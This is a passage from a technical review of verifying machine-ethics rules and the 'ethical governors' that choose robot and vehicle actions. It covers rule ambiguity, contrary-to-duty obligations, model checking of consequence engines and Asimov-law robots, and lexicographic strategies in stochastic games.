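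Satisfiability checking also shows that the home robot's rules are too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the fall rule forbids the robot from calling for help when the user may need it most. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that it applies only to a user who is responsive and does not assent. This change requires the robot to be able to tell whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

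### Two readings of "unless"

Troquard and colleagues define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". Under this definition, "Obey an order to move unless a person is near" removes the duty to move when a person is near, but does not forbid moving. A designer who wants the cart to stand still must add "in which case do not move".

The meaning becomes less clear when a rule has several exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote rules for a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises at a rehabilitation centre. One rule, slightly reworded, is:

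- if the user is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute
- unless the user did too few repetitions, in which case encourage the user
- unless the robot has already encouraged the user, in which case ask for input on the screen
- unless the user has physical issues resulting from the exercises, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse

Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then has knee pain. If the exceptions are nested, the robot considers each one only when the one before it is true. This patient did enough repetitions, so the robot ignores all three exceptions and shows the next exercise. If the robot instead follows the last true clause, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

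The three conditions have eight possible combinations, and the two readings give different responses in four of them:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Nested exceptions | Last true clause wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Show next exercise | Suspend and alert nurse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Show next exercise | Suspend and alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Show next exercise | Ask for input |
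| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Suspend and alert nurse |

When De Sanctis and colleagues introduce SLEEC rules, they say the last clause takes priority, but their formal version nests the clauses. They say they chose the sequence deliberately, because checking for physical problems only after encouragement avoids unnecessary interruptions and helps the robot distinguish low motivation from a physical problem. They also acknowledge that the robot's ordinary mission software, outside the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. A verifier therefore needs evidence about that software before concluding that an injured patient will get help.

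The robot's software gave the expected response in all 750 simulated test cases. But the expected responses were based on the same interpretation of the rules as the software, so the tests could not show whether that interpretation was correct.

The mealtime rule has a similar structure. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. The exceptions are, in order, that the patient is asleep, is in REM sleep, or is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). The robot alerts the nurse to the risk only under the last exception. If the exceptions are nested, a patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder to eat.

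Logic alone cannot determine which reading is correct, because the same sentence can be bracketed either way. Troquard and colleagues use the nested version and mention the other in a footnote. Calinescu and colleagues let the "outermost" true exception decide. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, replace "unless" with a chain of "if" and "else if", in which the first true condition decides. In their version of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed, keeps them closed if the user is undressed but not highly distressed, and otherwise opens them. This version is easier to follow, but it leaves out the user's request, so taken literally it would have the robot open the curtains for anyone who is dressed.

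The most reliable way to settle the meaning is to list the combinations and ask the people who wrote the rule what should happen in each. For the exercise rule, a nurse would have to consider only eight cases.

### Duties after a violation

Some duties arise only when a machine has broken another rule. The cart must not hit anyone, but if it does, it must sound an alarm. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, handles them badly. In this logic, O(p) means "p ought to be the case" and is true if p holds in every ideal version of the situation, so O(p) and O(¬p) cannot both be true.

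The philosopher Roderick Chisholm identified the problem in 1963. A version for the cart has four statements:

1. The cart ought not to hit anyone: O(¬hit).
2. It ought to be that if the cart hits nobody, it does not sound the alarm: O(¬hit → ¬alarm).
3. If the cart hits someone, it ought to sound the alarm: hit → O(alarm).
4. The cart hits someone: hit.

These statements are compatible in ordinary language, but in the logic the first two imply O(¬alarm) and the last two imply O(alarm), which is a contradiction. Writing the third statement as O(hit → alarm) avoids the contradiction but makes the duty meaningless. In every ideal version, the cart hits nobody, so every statement that begins "if the cart hits someone" is true there, including "if the cart hits someone, it drives away".

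James Forrester published a related puzzle in 1984. Suppose the cart can no longer avoid a worker and ought at least to hit the worker slowly. Hitting someone slowly is a way of hitting them, so it follows in the logic that the cart ought to hit the worker.

Later logics use conditional obligations such as O(alarm | hit), which is true if the alarm sounds in the best of the outcomes where the cart hits someone. Evaluating this formula requires a ranking of imperfect outcomes, which violation scores can provide. For example, a rulebook can rank a slow collision followed by an alarm above a fast one followed by silence.

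The SLEEC language has an "otherwise" clause for missed deadlines. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a hospital robot that meets a patient must examine them within 30 minutes, otherwise visit them within the next 5 minutes. A robot that never examines anyone on time but always makes the later visit still satisfies this rule. In the form of SLEEC that LEGOS-SLEEC analyses, "otherwise" can follow only a duty to do something, not a prohibition. The collision alarm therefore needs its own rule, such as "when Collision then SoundAlarm".

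If the other rules forbid all collisions, no run that obeys every rule contains one, so by the definitions above the alarm rule is both a vacuous conflict and redundant. But deleting it would remove the cart's accident procedure. To check the rule properly, an engineer should lift the ban on collisions, assume one has happened, and test the remaining rules again.

### Drafting and repairing rules with software

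Both checking methods treat the names of events as symbols without meaning. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a low battery triggers two rules, one to mute notifications and the other to warn the user. People see the conflict at once, but the checkers detect it only if someone specifies that the two responses are incompatible.

In their 2024 study, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose such relations for the nine systems. A filter removed relations that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the rest. They judged 50 of the 103 proposals wrong, including 19 of the 25 for one driving system. The 53 correct relations revealed 13 new faults, six of them vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies.

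The human review was essential because a false relation can raise a false alarm or make a necessary rule appear redundant. The second problem can occur when the model incorrectly identifies one event as always including another. The error rate does not count relations that the model missed.

More recent work uses language models at other stages. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a tool that helps people understand and resolve faults in SLEEC rules. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026), Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to draft driving rules from goals written in ordinary language. The model lists conditions for achieving a goal, merges duplicates, translates each condition into logic, and assesses which sets of conditions are sufficient.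 For merging into heavy traffic, it produced eight conditions and reduced them to four.

Rehan and colleagues tried two scenarios and did not measure an error rate, but their published examples contain mistakes. The model translated "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" into a formula meaning that if traffic is not dense, the car has safe distances in front and behind. The formula does not require the car to keep any distance, and it is false when the car tailgates the only other vehicle on the road. In the other scenario, one set of conditions that supposedly guarantees a constant speed on a motorway does not rule out an obstacle in the road.

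A satisfiability checker might accept the distance formula, because a false statement can be consistent with all the other rules. Rehan and colleagues leave solver-based detection of conflicts with existing rules to future work. They found that the output depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but somebody still has to compare each formula with the sentence it came from.

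Fixed templates avoid this kind of variation. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) uses them to turn a structured model of a system's goals into SLEEC rules, so the same goals always produce the same rules. In the paper's case study, a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health, LEGOS-SLEEC found a situational conflict. If the patient limits consent to partial tracking during outdoor monitoring, one rule requires the monitoring to continue and another forbids it.

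Two requirements experts and the system's engineer negotiated a repair. The engineer explained that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function, so the group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. These changes resolved the conflict, but the system can now keep tracking the patient after they stop agreeing to it, and no patient took part in the negotiation.

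## Model checking the software that chooses actions

When the rules are clear and consistent, a verifier can check whether the decision layer follows them. Researchers have mostly studied a small component called an ethical governor, which compares the available actions and allows only the acceptable ones. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first ethical governor, designed for automated weapons. It blocked any use of lethal force that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

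A governor receives a list of actions with their predicted outcomes and chooses one. A model checker can therefore give it every possible list and check every choice. Most of the studies below used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which runs the governor's program, then backtracks and runs it again with different inputs. The properties being checked refer to the program's beliefs, so the proofs hold even if those beliefs are wrong.

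### The consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor called a consequence engine for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a target while other e-pucks, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The robot could save them by driving towards them, because they were programmed to avoid obstacles. When one e-puck was in danger, the robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

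That engine combined its scores in a weighted sum. In 2015, Dennis and colleagues wrote a new version that uses a strict priority order. It works in four steps:

1. Simulate each available action and record what happens to the humans and the robot.
2. Score each outcome, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
3. Add up the human scores for each action, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
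4. Among those, keep only the actions with the lowest robot total.

The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. Suppose a human is about to fall and the robot has four options:

| Action | Predicted outcome | Human score | Robot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | Human falls | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | Human falls | 10 | 0 |
| Block the path early | Human and robot collide | 4 | 4 |
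| Block the path at the edge | They collide and the robot falls | 4 | 14 |

The human filter keeps the two blocking actions, and the robot filter then keeps only the early block.

The order between humans and robots is strict, but the engine adds up the scores within each group. Three collisions total 12 and one fall scores 10, so with these scores the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. This can't happen with only two people, whose collisions total at most 8.

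### The grid experiment

Model checking needs a finite model, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid and put a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because in some states the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall. The researchers instead proved, for each human, that the human does not fall if the robot always has a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger.

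The property holds for both humans, which is surprising because the robot cannot rescue two people at once. Before the humans move, neither appears to be in danger, so the robot first goes to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner. From there, the hole blocks the way to human 2 whenever both humans are in danger. The condition is then false, so the property holds whether or not human 2 falls.

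Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls, but human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. Someone who read only the conditional property might think human 2 was fairly safe.

The model also predicted the physical robots' behaviour poorly. At least one human survives in every run of the model but in 58% of runs in the arena, and both survive in 28% of runs of the model but in 9% in the arena. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, on which the robot can reach any square in one step.

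### Checking the engine on its own

To get results that did not depend on the grid, Dennis and colleagues checked the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions. For each action, any combination of four outcomes could occur: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. Each action therefore had 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and the four actions together had 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. AJPF explored them all and proved that:

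- if the engine selects an action that lets the human fall, every other action also lets the human fall
- if it selects an action in which the robot falls, every other action leads to the human falling, the human colliding or the robot falling

The researchers proved similar theorems for the two kinds of collision and concluded that the engine followed the intended priorities. The program does follow them, but the theorems alone prove a weaker claim.

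### An aircraft choosing where to land

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applied a similar idea to a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight, the aircraft uses plans that are assumed to follow the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or the current one fails, it requests new ones from a separate planner, each labelled with the rules it might break. It selects the plan whose worst breach is least serious, and if two plans tie, it compares their lesser breaches.

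In one scenario the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three options, with rank 5 as the most serious breach:

| Landing site | Rules at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), flying too low (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Hitting people (5), flying too low (2) |
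| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), flying too low (2) |

The aircraft chooses the road. The field with power lines carries the same rank 4 risk, but adds a rank 3 one.

The 2013 proofs concern a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and the required right turn has failed. The planner offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule, a return to base risks a collision with an aircraft, and an emergency landing risks the same collision and also breaks two lesser rules. AJPF checked every combination of plans succeeding and failing. For each of the four rules, it proved that if the chosen plan breaks that rule, every untried plan breaks the same rule or another at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

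*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a 2016 journal article that returned to the landing problem, adding an empty field to the options and varying which sites were available. The researchers checked, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. This tests the ranking of the rules as well as the program. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists a further check with unnamed plans and every combination of broken rules.

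Such proofs take the ranking in the program as given. In a third scenario from 2013, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Hitting a crewed aircraft is ranked as the worst outcome in the text, but the printed program lists the ranks in reverse. This is probably a mistake, because in the text the aircraft turns left, which risks only damage to itself and the runway lights. The program as printed would steer straight at the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it followed its own ranking would still succeed.

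### What the "least bad option" theorem misses

The consequence engine and aircraft proofs establish versions of the same theorem: if the chosen action breaks a rule, every alternative breaks that rule or a more important one. This holds for any program that follows a strict priority order. For example, if rule 1 is the most important and the chosen action breaks rule 3, there cannot be an alternative that keeps rules 1, 2 and 3. Such an alternative would keep the most important rule on which the two actions differ, so the program would have chosen it instead.

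The converse is false. Suppose action A breaks rules 1 and 3, and action B breaks only rule 1. A program that chooses A satisfies the theorem, because B also breaks rule 1, which has higher priority than rule 3. But strict priority requires B, because both actions break rule 1 and keep rule 2, and only B keeps rule 3.

In effect, the theorem compares actions only by the most important rule each one breaks. If every available action breaks rule 1, the program may choose any of them, however many other rules it breaks. With four rules, an action can break any of 16 sets of rules, so there are 120 pairs of different sets. A program choosing between two actions can choose the worse one in 120 ways, one for each pair. The theorem excludes 85 of these errors, but not the 35 in which the most important rule broken is the same for both actions.

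The published examples have this gap too. An aircraft that chose the field with power lines over the road would satisfy the theorem, because both other sites involve a breach of rank 4 or 5. In the head-on scenario, once the left turn has failed, choosing the emergency landing over the return to base would satisfy all four proved formulas.

The consequence engine's theorems would also miss a plausible programming error. Suppose the engine skipped the robot filter whenever every action hurts a human. In the earlier table, it could then choose to block the path at the edge, losing the robot without protecting the human. This choice satisfies the theorems because every alternative also hurts the human. The faulty program would pass all 65,536 cases.

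The real programs do apply their lower priorities, but the proofs cover less than a summary can suggest. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, says this line of work shows that verification can prove an agent picks the most ethical plan available. Verifying the four formulas from 2013 does not prove this, though Dennis and colleagues noted that verifying further formulas of the same kind could.

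A verifier should check a stronger property. If the chosen action breaks a rule that an alternative keeps, the alternative must break a more important rule that the chosen action keeps. For a chosen action a, each alternative b and each rule i, this is

□(chosen(a) ∧ breaks(a, i) ∧ ¬breaks(b, i) → ∃j < i: breaks(b, j) ∧ ¬breaks(a, j))

where j < i means that rule j is more important than rule i. This catches the choice of A over B, because A breaks rule 3, B keeps it, and B breaks no higher rule that A keeps. The property is equivalent to strict priority: on the most important rule where two actions differ, no higher rule can excuse the chosen action, so it must be the one that keeps the rule. For rules with violation scores, "breaks" becomes "scores worse than the other action".

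If each rule is either kept or broken, weighting four rules 8, 4, 2 and 1, from highest priority to lowest, gives a shorter test. The weights of the rules the chosen action breaks must add up to no more than the total for any alternative.

The verifier also needs to prove that the program eventually chooses an action, because a program that never chooses one satisfies every property of the form "if it chooses this action, then ...".

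### A robot governed by Asimov's laws

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues proved properties of the stronger kind in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One stood in for a human and walked in a straight line to its destination. The other had a governor based on Asimov's laws, which were chosen as a familiar test case rather than a recommended code of ethics.

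The governor simulates each destination that the controller proposes. If the human would come too close to danger in every simulation, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. The governor then compares the options by the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from the place it was ordered to go, and the robot's own distance from danger. If options still tie, it prefers a shorter walk when the human is close to danger and a longer wait at the interception point otherwise.

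In one demonstration, the "human" ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object and then walked towards the same object. The robot first intercepted the human, putting the first law above the order. Once the human stopped, the robot approached the object as ordered, putting obedience above its own safety. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each of five such tests.

They then used AJPF to check the part of the governor that makes the comparisons. For two tasks, they proved the following whenever the governor chooses task 1:

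| Law | Property proved |
|---|---|
| First | Task 2 is not safer for the human |
| Second | If task 2 brings the robot closer to where it was ordered to go, task 2 puts the human in more danger |
| Third | If task 2 is safer for the robot, task 2 leaves the robot further from where it was ordered to go or puts the human in more danger |

These versions follow the paper's verbal explanations because its printed formulas for the first and third laws do not match those explanations. Together, the properties put the three laws in strict order of priority. If two tasks are equally dangerous for the human and equally obedient, then under the third property the governor must not choose the one that is more dangerous for the robot.

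Dennis and Fisher's 2024 summary omits this detail. It says that if a selected task violated the third law, all the other plans violated the first or second. A program could meet that condition and still choose A over B in the earlier example.

The proofs cover what the governor does with the results of its comparisons, but not the code that makes them. AJPF treats "task 1 is safer for the human" as an input that may be true or false. If a programmer had reversed the distance comparison, the proofs would still succeed, and the robot would prefer tasks that put the human in more danger. The proofs also do not check the threshold, usually 1.5 metres in the demonstrations, beyond which the governor treats all distances from danger as equally safe.

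### State explosion

With two tasks, each Asimov proof covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week because the model had become too large.

Many of the model's states were impossible. For example, task 1 could be safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Each of the three pairs of tasks has three possible results (either task is better, or they tie), which gives 27 patterns for each measure, but real distances can produce at most 13. When the comparisons form a cycle, no task is best and the governor chooses none, so the attempt to prove that it always chooses a task failed.

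Bremner and colleagues then assumed that the comparisons were consistent, which removed the cycles. The three-task model had 1,708,076 states, and the proofs for the three laws took 64, 73 and 76 hours on a desktop computer. Adding one task made each proof take over 5,000 times as long. They also proved that the governor always chooses a task.

In the demonstrations, however, the robot compared up to five options: two objects and three interception points. With three tasks, there are at most 13³ × 6 = 13,182 consistent combinations of rankings, because three measures allow ties and one tie-breaker does not. With five, there are up to 541³ × 120, or about 19 billion. If proof time grew in proportion, the shortest three-task proof would take more than 10,000 years with five tasks.

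The consequence engine has the same problem, because each extra action multiplies the number of cases by 16. The robot could have up to 25 destinations on the grid, which would give 16²⁵ cases, or about 10³⁰.

A short mathematical argument can avoid most of this work. The Asimov governor chooses a task only if it beats every other task in a one-to-one comparison, so any wrong choice among five tasks would also be a wrong choice between two of them, which the two-task proof excludes. Checking three tasks is enough to show that there is always a best task. The tie-breaker ensures that one task in each pair wins, and any cycle of wins among five tasks implies a cycle among three of them.

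This shortcut doesn't work for controllers that allow slack from the best available plan, because their choice between two plans can depend on a third.

Some of the slowness came from AJPF itself, which is designed to run a program's real code. This takes more computation than checking a simplified model. Bremner and colleagues did not get the benefit of checking the robot's real code, because they first had to translate it from Python into a model. They recommended a checker that works directly on Python.

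Newer projects have handled this problem in different ways. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF, but with decision-making software written in Gwendolen, a language whose programs the tool can check directly. The proof then covers the code that the robot will run, and the check does not slow the robot down because it happens beforehand. De Sanctis and colleagues instead tested their rule model for the exercise robot with random simulated inputs and looked for rules that could never trigger. Random simulation can handle larger models, but it may miss a combination of inputs that causes a failure.

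### Looking only one step ahead

A governor can make the best choice at every step and still reach a situation where every remaining action is bad. The consequence engine simulates only one robot action at a time. On the grid, moving to the far corner was harmless at first but left human 2 out of reach one step later, even though all four theorems about the engine's choices held throughout.

To find this kind of failure, a verifier has to model the controller together with its surroundings and check whole runs. A useful property to check is that every reachable state has at least one available action that satisfies the most important rule. If the property fails, the counterexample shows the earlier choices that led to a state with no such action.

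More recent papers propose decision methods that consider longer sequences of actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses sequences in which actions have uncertain results. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors and consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. This total would reveal many small violations, but it records only past behaviour, so it would not have helped the robot avoid the far corner.

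### Simulators and changing contexts

Every choice also depends on the simulator. In the Asimov governor's simulations, the human walked in a straight line to an object, did not know which objects were dangerous, and stopped within half a metre of the robot. In some demonstrations, errors in the predicted walking times made the robot reach the human from the side, but it still arrived in time because the governor made new predictions about once a second. A person who changed direction suddenly might leave too little time for a correction, even though every proved property still held.

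In 2018, Dennis and Fisher pointed out that simulation can predict collisions but is not effective for assessing risks to a person's freedom to make their own choices. They suggested giving a governor several sources of evidence, each specialised in one kind of risk. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) takes a related approach for robot arms by combining a continuous estimate of risk with a logical check of the rules. A verifier would have to test the estimate separately, because the logical check cannot correct for a risk that the estimate misses.

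The consequence engine also gives each outcome the same score in every situation, and it always puts humans before the robot. Designers cannot specify that the robot may come slightly too close to a person to save itself from destruction. Dennis and colleagues expected this inflexibility to cause trouble in homes, where a robot may have to weigh a person's privacy against a duty to report a problem.

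The aircraft has a separate ranking of rules for each phase of flight, such as landing or taxiing. This works only if its designers know every phase in advance and the aircraft is never in two at once. If two phases overlap, one ranking may include a rule about people and the other a rule about aircraft, with no order of priority between those two rules.

Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build a model that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and then check it with temporal logic. According to *Formal Raising*, their method also covers changes of context and systems with several agents, and they demonstrated it on an uncrewed aircraft. However, the three classes do not rank one forbidden action above another, so an aircraft whose available landing sites are all forbidden would still need a priority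 order.

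## Ordered rules when outcomes are uncertain

A governor that ranks actions by their predicted outcomes assumes its predictions are correct. But a warehouse cart's wheels may slip when it brakes, and a worker at a junction may turn either way, so the same action will not always keep a rule. The controller must therefore apply the priority order to probabilities, first maximising the probability of keeping rule 1. Among the strategies that do this, it picks one that maximises the probability of keeping rule 2, and so on down the list.

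Suppose the cart can cross a busy junction in three ways:

| Strategy | Keeps clear of people | Keeps the goods intact |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 98% | 100% |
| Creep through | 99% | 95% |
| Wait for a gap, then hurry | 99% | 90% |

Driving through drops out on the first rule. The other two strategies tie there, and creeping wins on the second.

### Decision processes and games

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. In each state the controller chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. A stochastic game adds an opponent who chooses the action in some states. The opponent can represent people whose behaviour nobody can assign probabilities to, and the controller is judged only by what it achieves against the opponent's best play.

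The result of a calculation, called the lexicographic value, is a list of probabilities, one per rule, with the most important rule first. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives*, calculated it for a robot that cleans a two-storey house. The robot starts upstairs. If it tries to clean the stairs, it falls with probability 0.5, and after a fall it can clean only the ground floor.

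| Order of importance | Keeps cleaning upper floor | Cleans stairs | Keeps cleaning ground floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper floor, stairs, ground floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs, upper floor, ground floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ground floor, stairs, upper floor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the upper floor first, the robot never risks the stairs. In the middle row, the robot either cleans both the stairs and the upper floor or falls and cleans only the ground floor. The row doesn't show that these two successes always occur together, which might matter to the owner.

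Under strict priority, choosing actions at random never improves the lexicographic value in a broad class of decision processes, according to *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), though there are exceptions outside that class. An engineer can therefore usually require a controller to make the same choice whenever the same history recurs, which helps verifiers and makes the controller's decisions easier to reproduce after an accident. Under the assumptions of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a single fixed strategy is also best from every starting state.

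### Solving for one rule at a time

In 2020, Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, published an algorithm for games in which each rule says either "reach one of these states" or "avoid these states". Its basic idea is simple:

1. For every state, calculate the best probability of keeping rule 1 against the strongest opponent.
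2. Delete every action of the controller that would lower this probability, and every move of the opponent that would raise it.
3. Repeat with rule 2 on what is left, then with rule 3, and so on.

Their example game is abstract, but it fits a robot in a burning building. Rule 1 is to reach a trapped person, and rule 2 is to avoid damage to the robot. The opponent first decides whether a fire door is open. If it is, the robot reaches the person undamaged. If it is shut, the robot goes along a corridor to a junction, where it has three options:

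| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| Back off | The robot returns to the corridor and then to the junction |
| Stairs | Half the time it reaches the person but is damaged; otherwise it is damaged without reaching anyone |
| Tunnel | Half the time it reaches the person but is damaged; otherwise it ends up in a side room, cut off from the person, where it has an even chance of damage |

The best probability of reaching the person from the junction is 1/2, by the stairs or the tunnel. If the opponent opened the door, this would rise to 1, so the algorithm deletes that move and the door stays shut. The algorithm keeps all three options at the junction, including backing off, because that option leads straight back to the junction, where the probability is still 1/2.

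The second round of the simple algorithm now gives the wrong value. The surest way to avoid damage is to back off, return, and back off again for ever. This avoids damage with probability 1, so the algorithm would report a value of (1/2, 1), which no strategy achieves. A robot that backs off for ever gets (0, 1). Each step back keeps rule 1 achievable, but the robot breaks the rule by repeating the step endlessly and never reaching the person.

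Chatterjee and colleagues repair this by listing the final states, in which the robot has either reached the person or lost every chance of doing so. A strategy must enter one of these states with probability 1. The algorithm then scores each final state by the best probability of avoiding damage from there, and maximises the average score on arrival:

- Backing off for ever never arrives, so it scores 0.
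- The stairs always end in damage, so they score 0.
- The tunnel leads to damage half the time and to the side room half the time, so it scores ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 1/4.

The robot takes the tunnel, and the value is (1/2, 1/4).

The repair is necessary only when an "avoid" rule ranks below a "reach" rule. If the cart's top rule is to avoid people and a lower one is to reach the loading bay, deleting actions is enough, because any mixture of the remaining actions satisfies the top rule with the maximum probability. Asimov's laws do need the repair, because the duty to rescue people ranks above the robot's duty to protect itself. With deletion alone, the robot could keep itself safe forever and never carry out a rescue that remained possible.

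Even with the repaired algorithm, the robot may back off a thousand times before taking the tunnel, and its value in this model stays the same. The delay would matter in a real fire, so the model needs a deadline or another rule about time.

Strategies that are equally likely to reach a target can take very different numbers of steps. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, where a robot crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, found a strategy with the highest possible probability of reaching the target, but it took 345 steps on average. Another strategy with the same probability took 34. Their method finds the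 faster strategy by deleting actions that lower the probability of success and then minimising the average number of steps in the runs that succeed.

### The cost of adding rules

In the fire example, every run ends in a state that settles whether each of the two rules was kept or broken. Many machines keep running after a rule is settled, and the best next action may then depend on which rules are already settled.

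Suppose a cart's higher-priority rule is to reach the dispatch area and its lower-priority rule is to visit the charger. Someone else controls the door out of the dispatch area and may keep it shut. The cart should visit the charger first, since going straight to dispatch could trap it there. This example, which follows another small game in the 2020 paper, shows that a machine may satisfy a lower-priority rule before a higher-priority one, so an inspector reading the log should not treat that order as a breach of priority.

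With n rules, the controller may have to distinguish 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of settled and unsettled rules. That is 7 for three rules, 1,023 for ten and 524,287 for nineteen. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that some games require this much memory, whatever algorithm is used.

Their other results say how hard it is to decide whether a given value is achievable:

| Situation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Game, fixed number of rules | Same complexity class as a single rule (NP ∩ coNP) |
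| Game, every rule settled only when the run ends | Same class, with any number of rules |
| Game, number of rules can grow | PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Decision process, rules about what happens infinitely often | Polynomial time |

The last row, from the 2023 paper, assumes that the rules already refer directly to states of the model. If engineers write them in temporal logic, translating one rule can increase its size doubly exponentially, and combining the translations further multiplies the size of the model.

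The published tests used few rules. Chatterjee and colleagues built their algorithm into PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for models with opponents, and ran it on an ordinary four-core computer in 2020:

| Model | Rules | States | Time | Average actions per state, before and after rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car in a road network | 2 | 502 | under 1 s | 1.56 → 1.07 |
| Robot saving a person, 10 × 10 grid | 2 | 400,000 | 548 s | 2.52 → 1.01 |
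| Intruder avoiding an observer, 20 × 20 grid | 3 | 1,436,404 | 281 s | 2.13 → 1.51 |

Solving the rescue model took about 25% longer than solving for each rule separately, and the intruder model took 1.7 times as long. The last column shows how much choice the top rule leaves. In the rescue model, almost every state had only one action left after rule 1, so the rule against damaging the robot had very little effect on the choice of action. Strict priority has the same tie problem with probabilities as it does with distances.

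Driving rulebooks are an example where many more objectives would be useful, although Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of none. A rulebook with 25 rules could require over 33 million combinations. An engineer would have to merge rules, or model a serious breach as the end of the run, before using this method on driving rulebooks.

A separate prototype, built on Storm for the 2023 paper, handled decision processes with rules written in temporal logic. It took 1,367 seconds to solve the largest, an 11,448-state model of a drone. A reinforcement-learning program solved the same problem in 213 seconds, but its probabilities are not guaranteed to be close to the true ones.

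### Rounding errors

The deletion step depends on whether two actions are exactly equal on rule 1, but computers usually calculate probabilities only approximately. The PRISM-games prototype stopped when no value changed by more than 10⁻⁸ in a round, so its results were approximate. A tiny error can cause the step to delete an action that should have stayed, which makes that action unavailable for rule 2.

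In *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024), Abernethy, Schapire and Syed prove that solving each step approximately can give a result far from the true optimum, however small the error. Their step-by-step method is similar to the one used for priority-ordered rules, but the theorem does not transfer directly because they rank quantities from smallest to largest instead of in a fixed order of importance. They also prove that this problem does not occur when the possible results form a convex polytope (a convex shape with flat sides) and the error allowed at each step is small enough.

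One remedy is to allow a little slack, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does. But the slack applies to each decision, so the losses can add up. If a cart makes 36,000 decisions in an hour and each may lower the probability of keeping rule 1 by 10⁻⁸, the total loss could reach 0.00036, which means breaking the rule in about one more hour out of every 2,800. A verifier can check for this by holding the finished strategy fixed and recalculating the probability of keeping each rule.

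### When there is no best strategy

Some rules must hold on every possible run, even one with probability zero. Combining such a rule with goals that only have to be met with some probability can leave the controller with no best strategy, because every strategy can be improved on.

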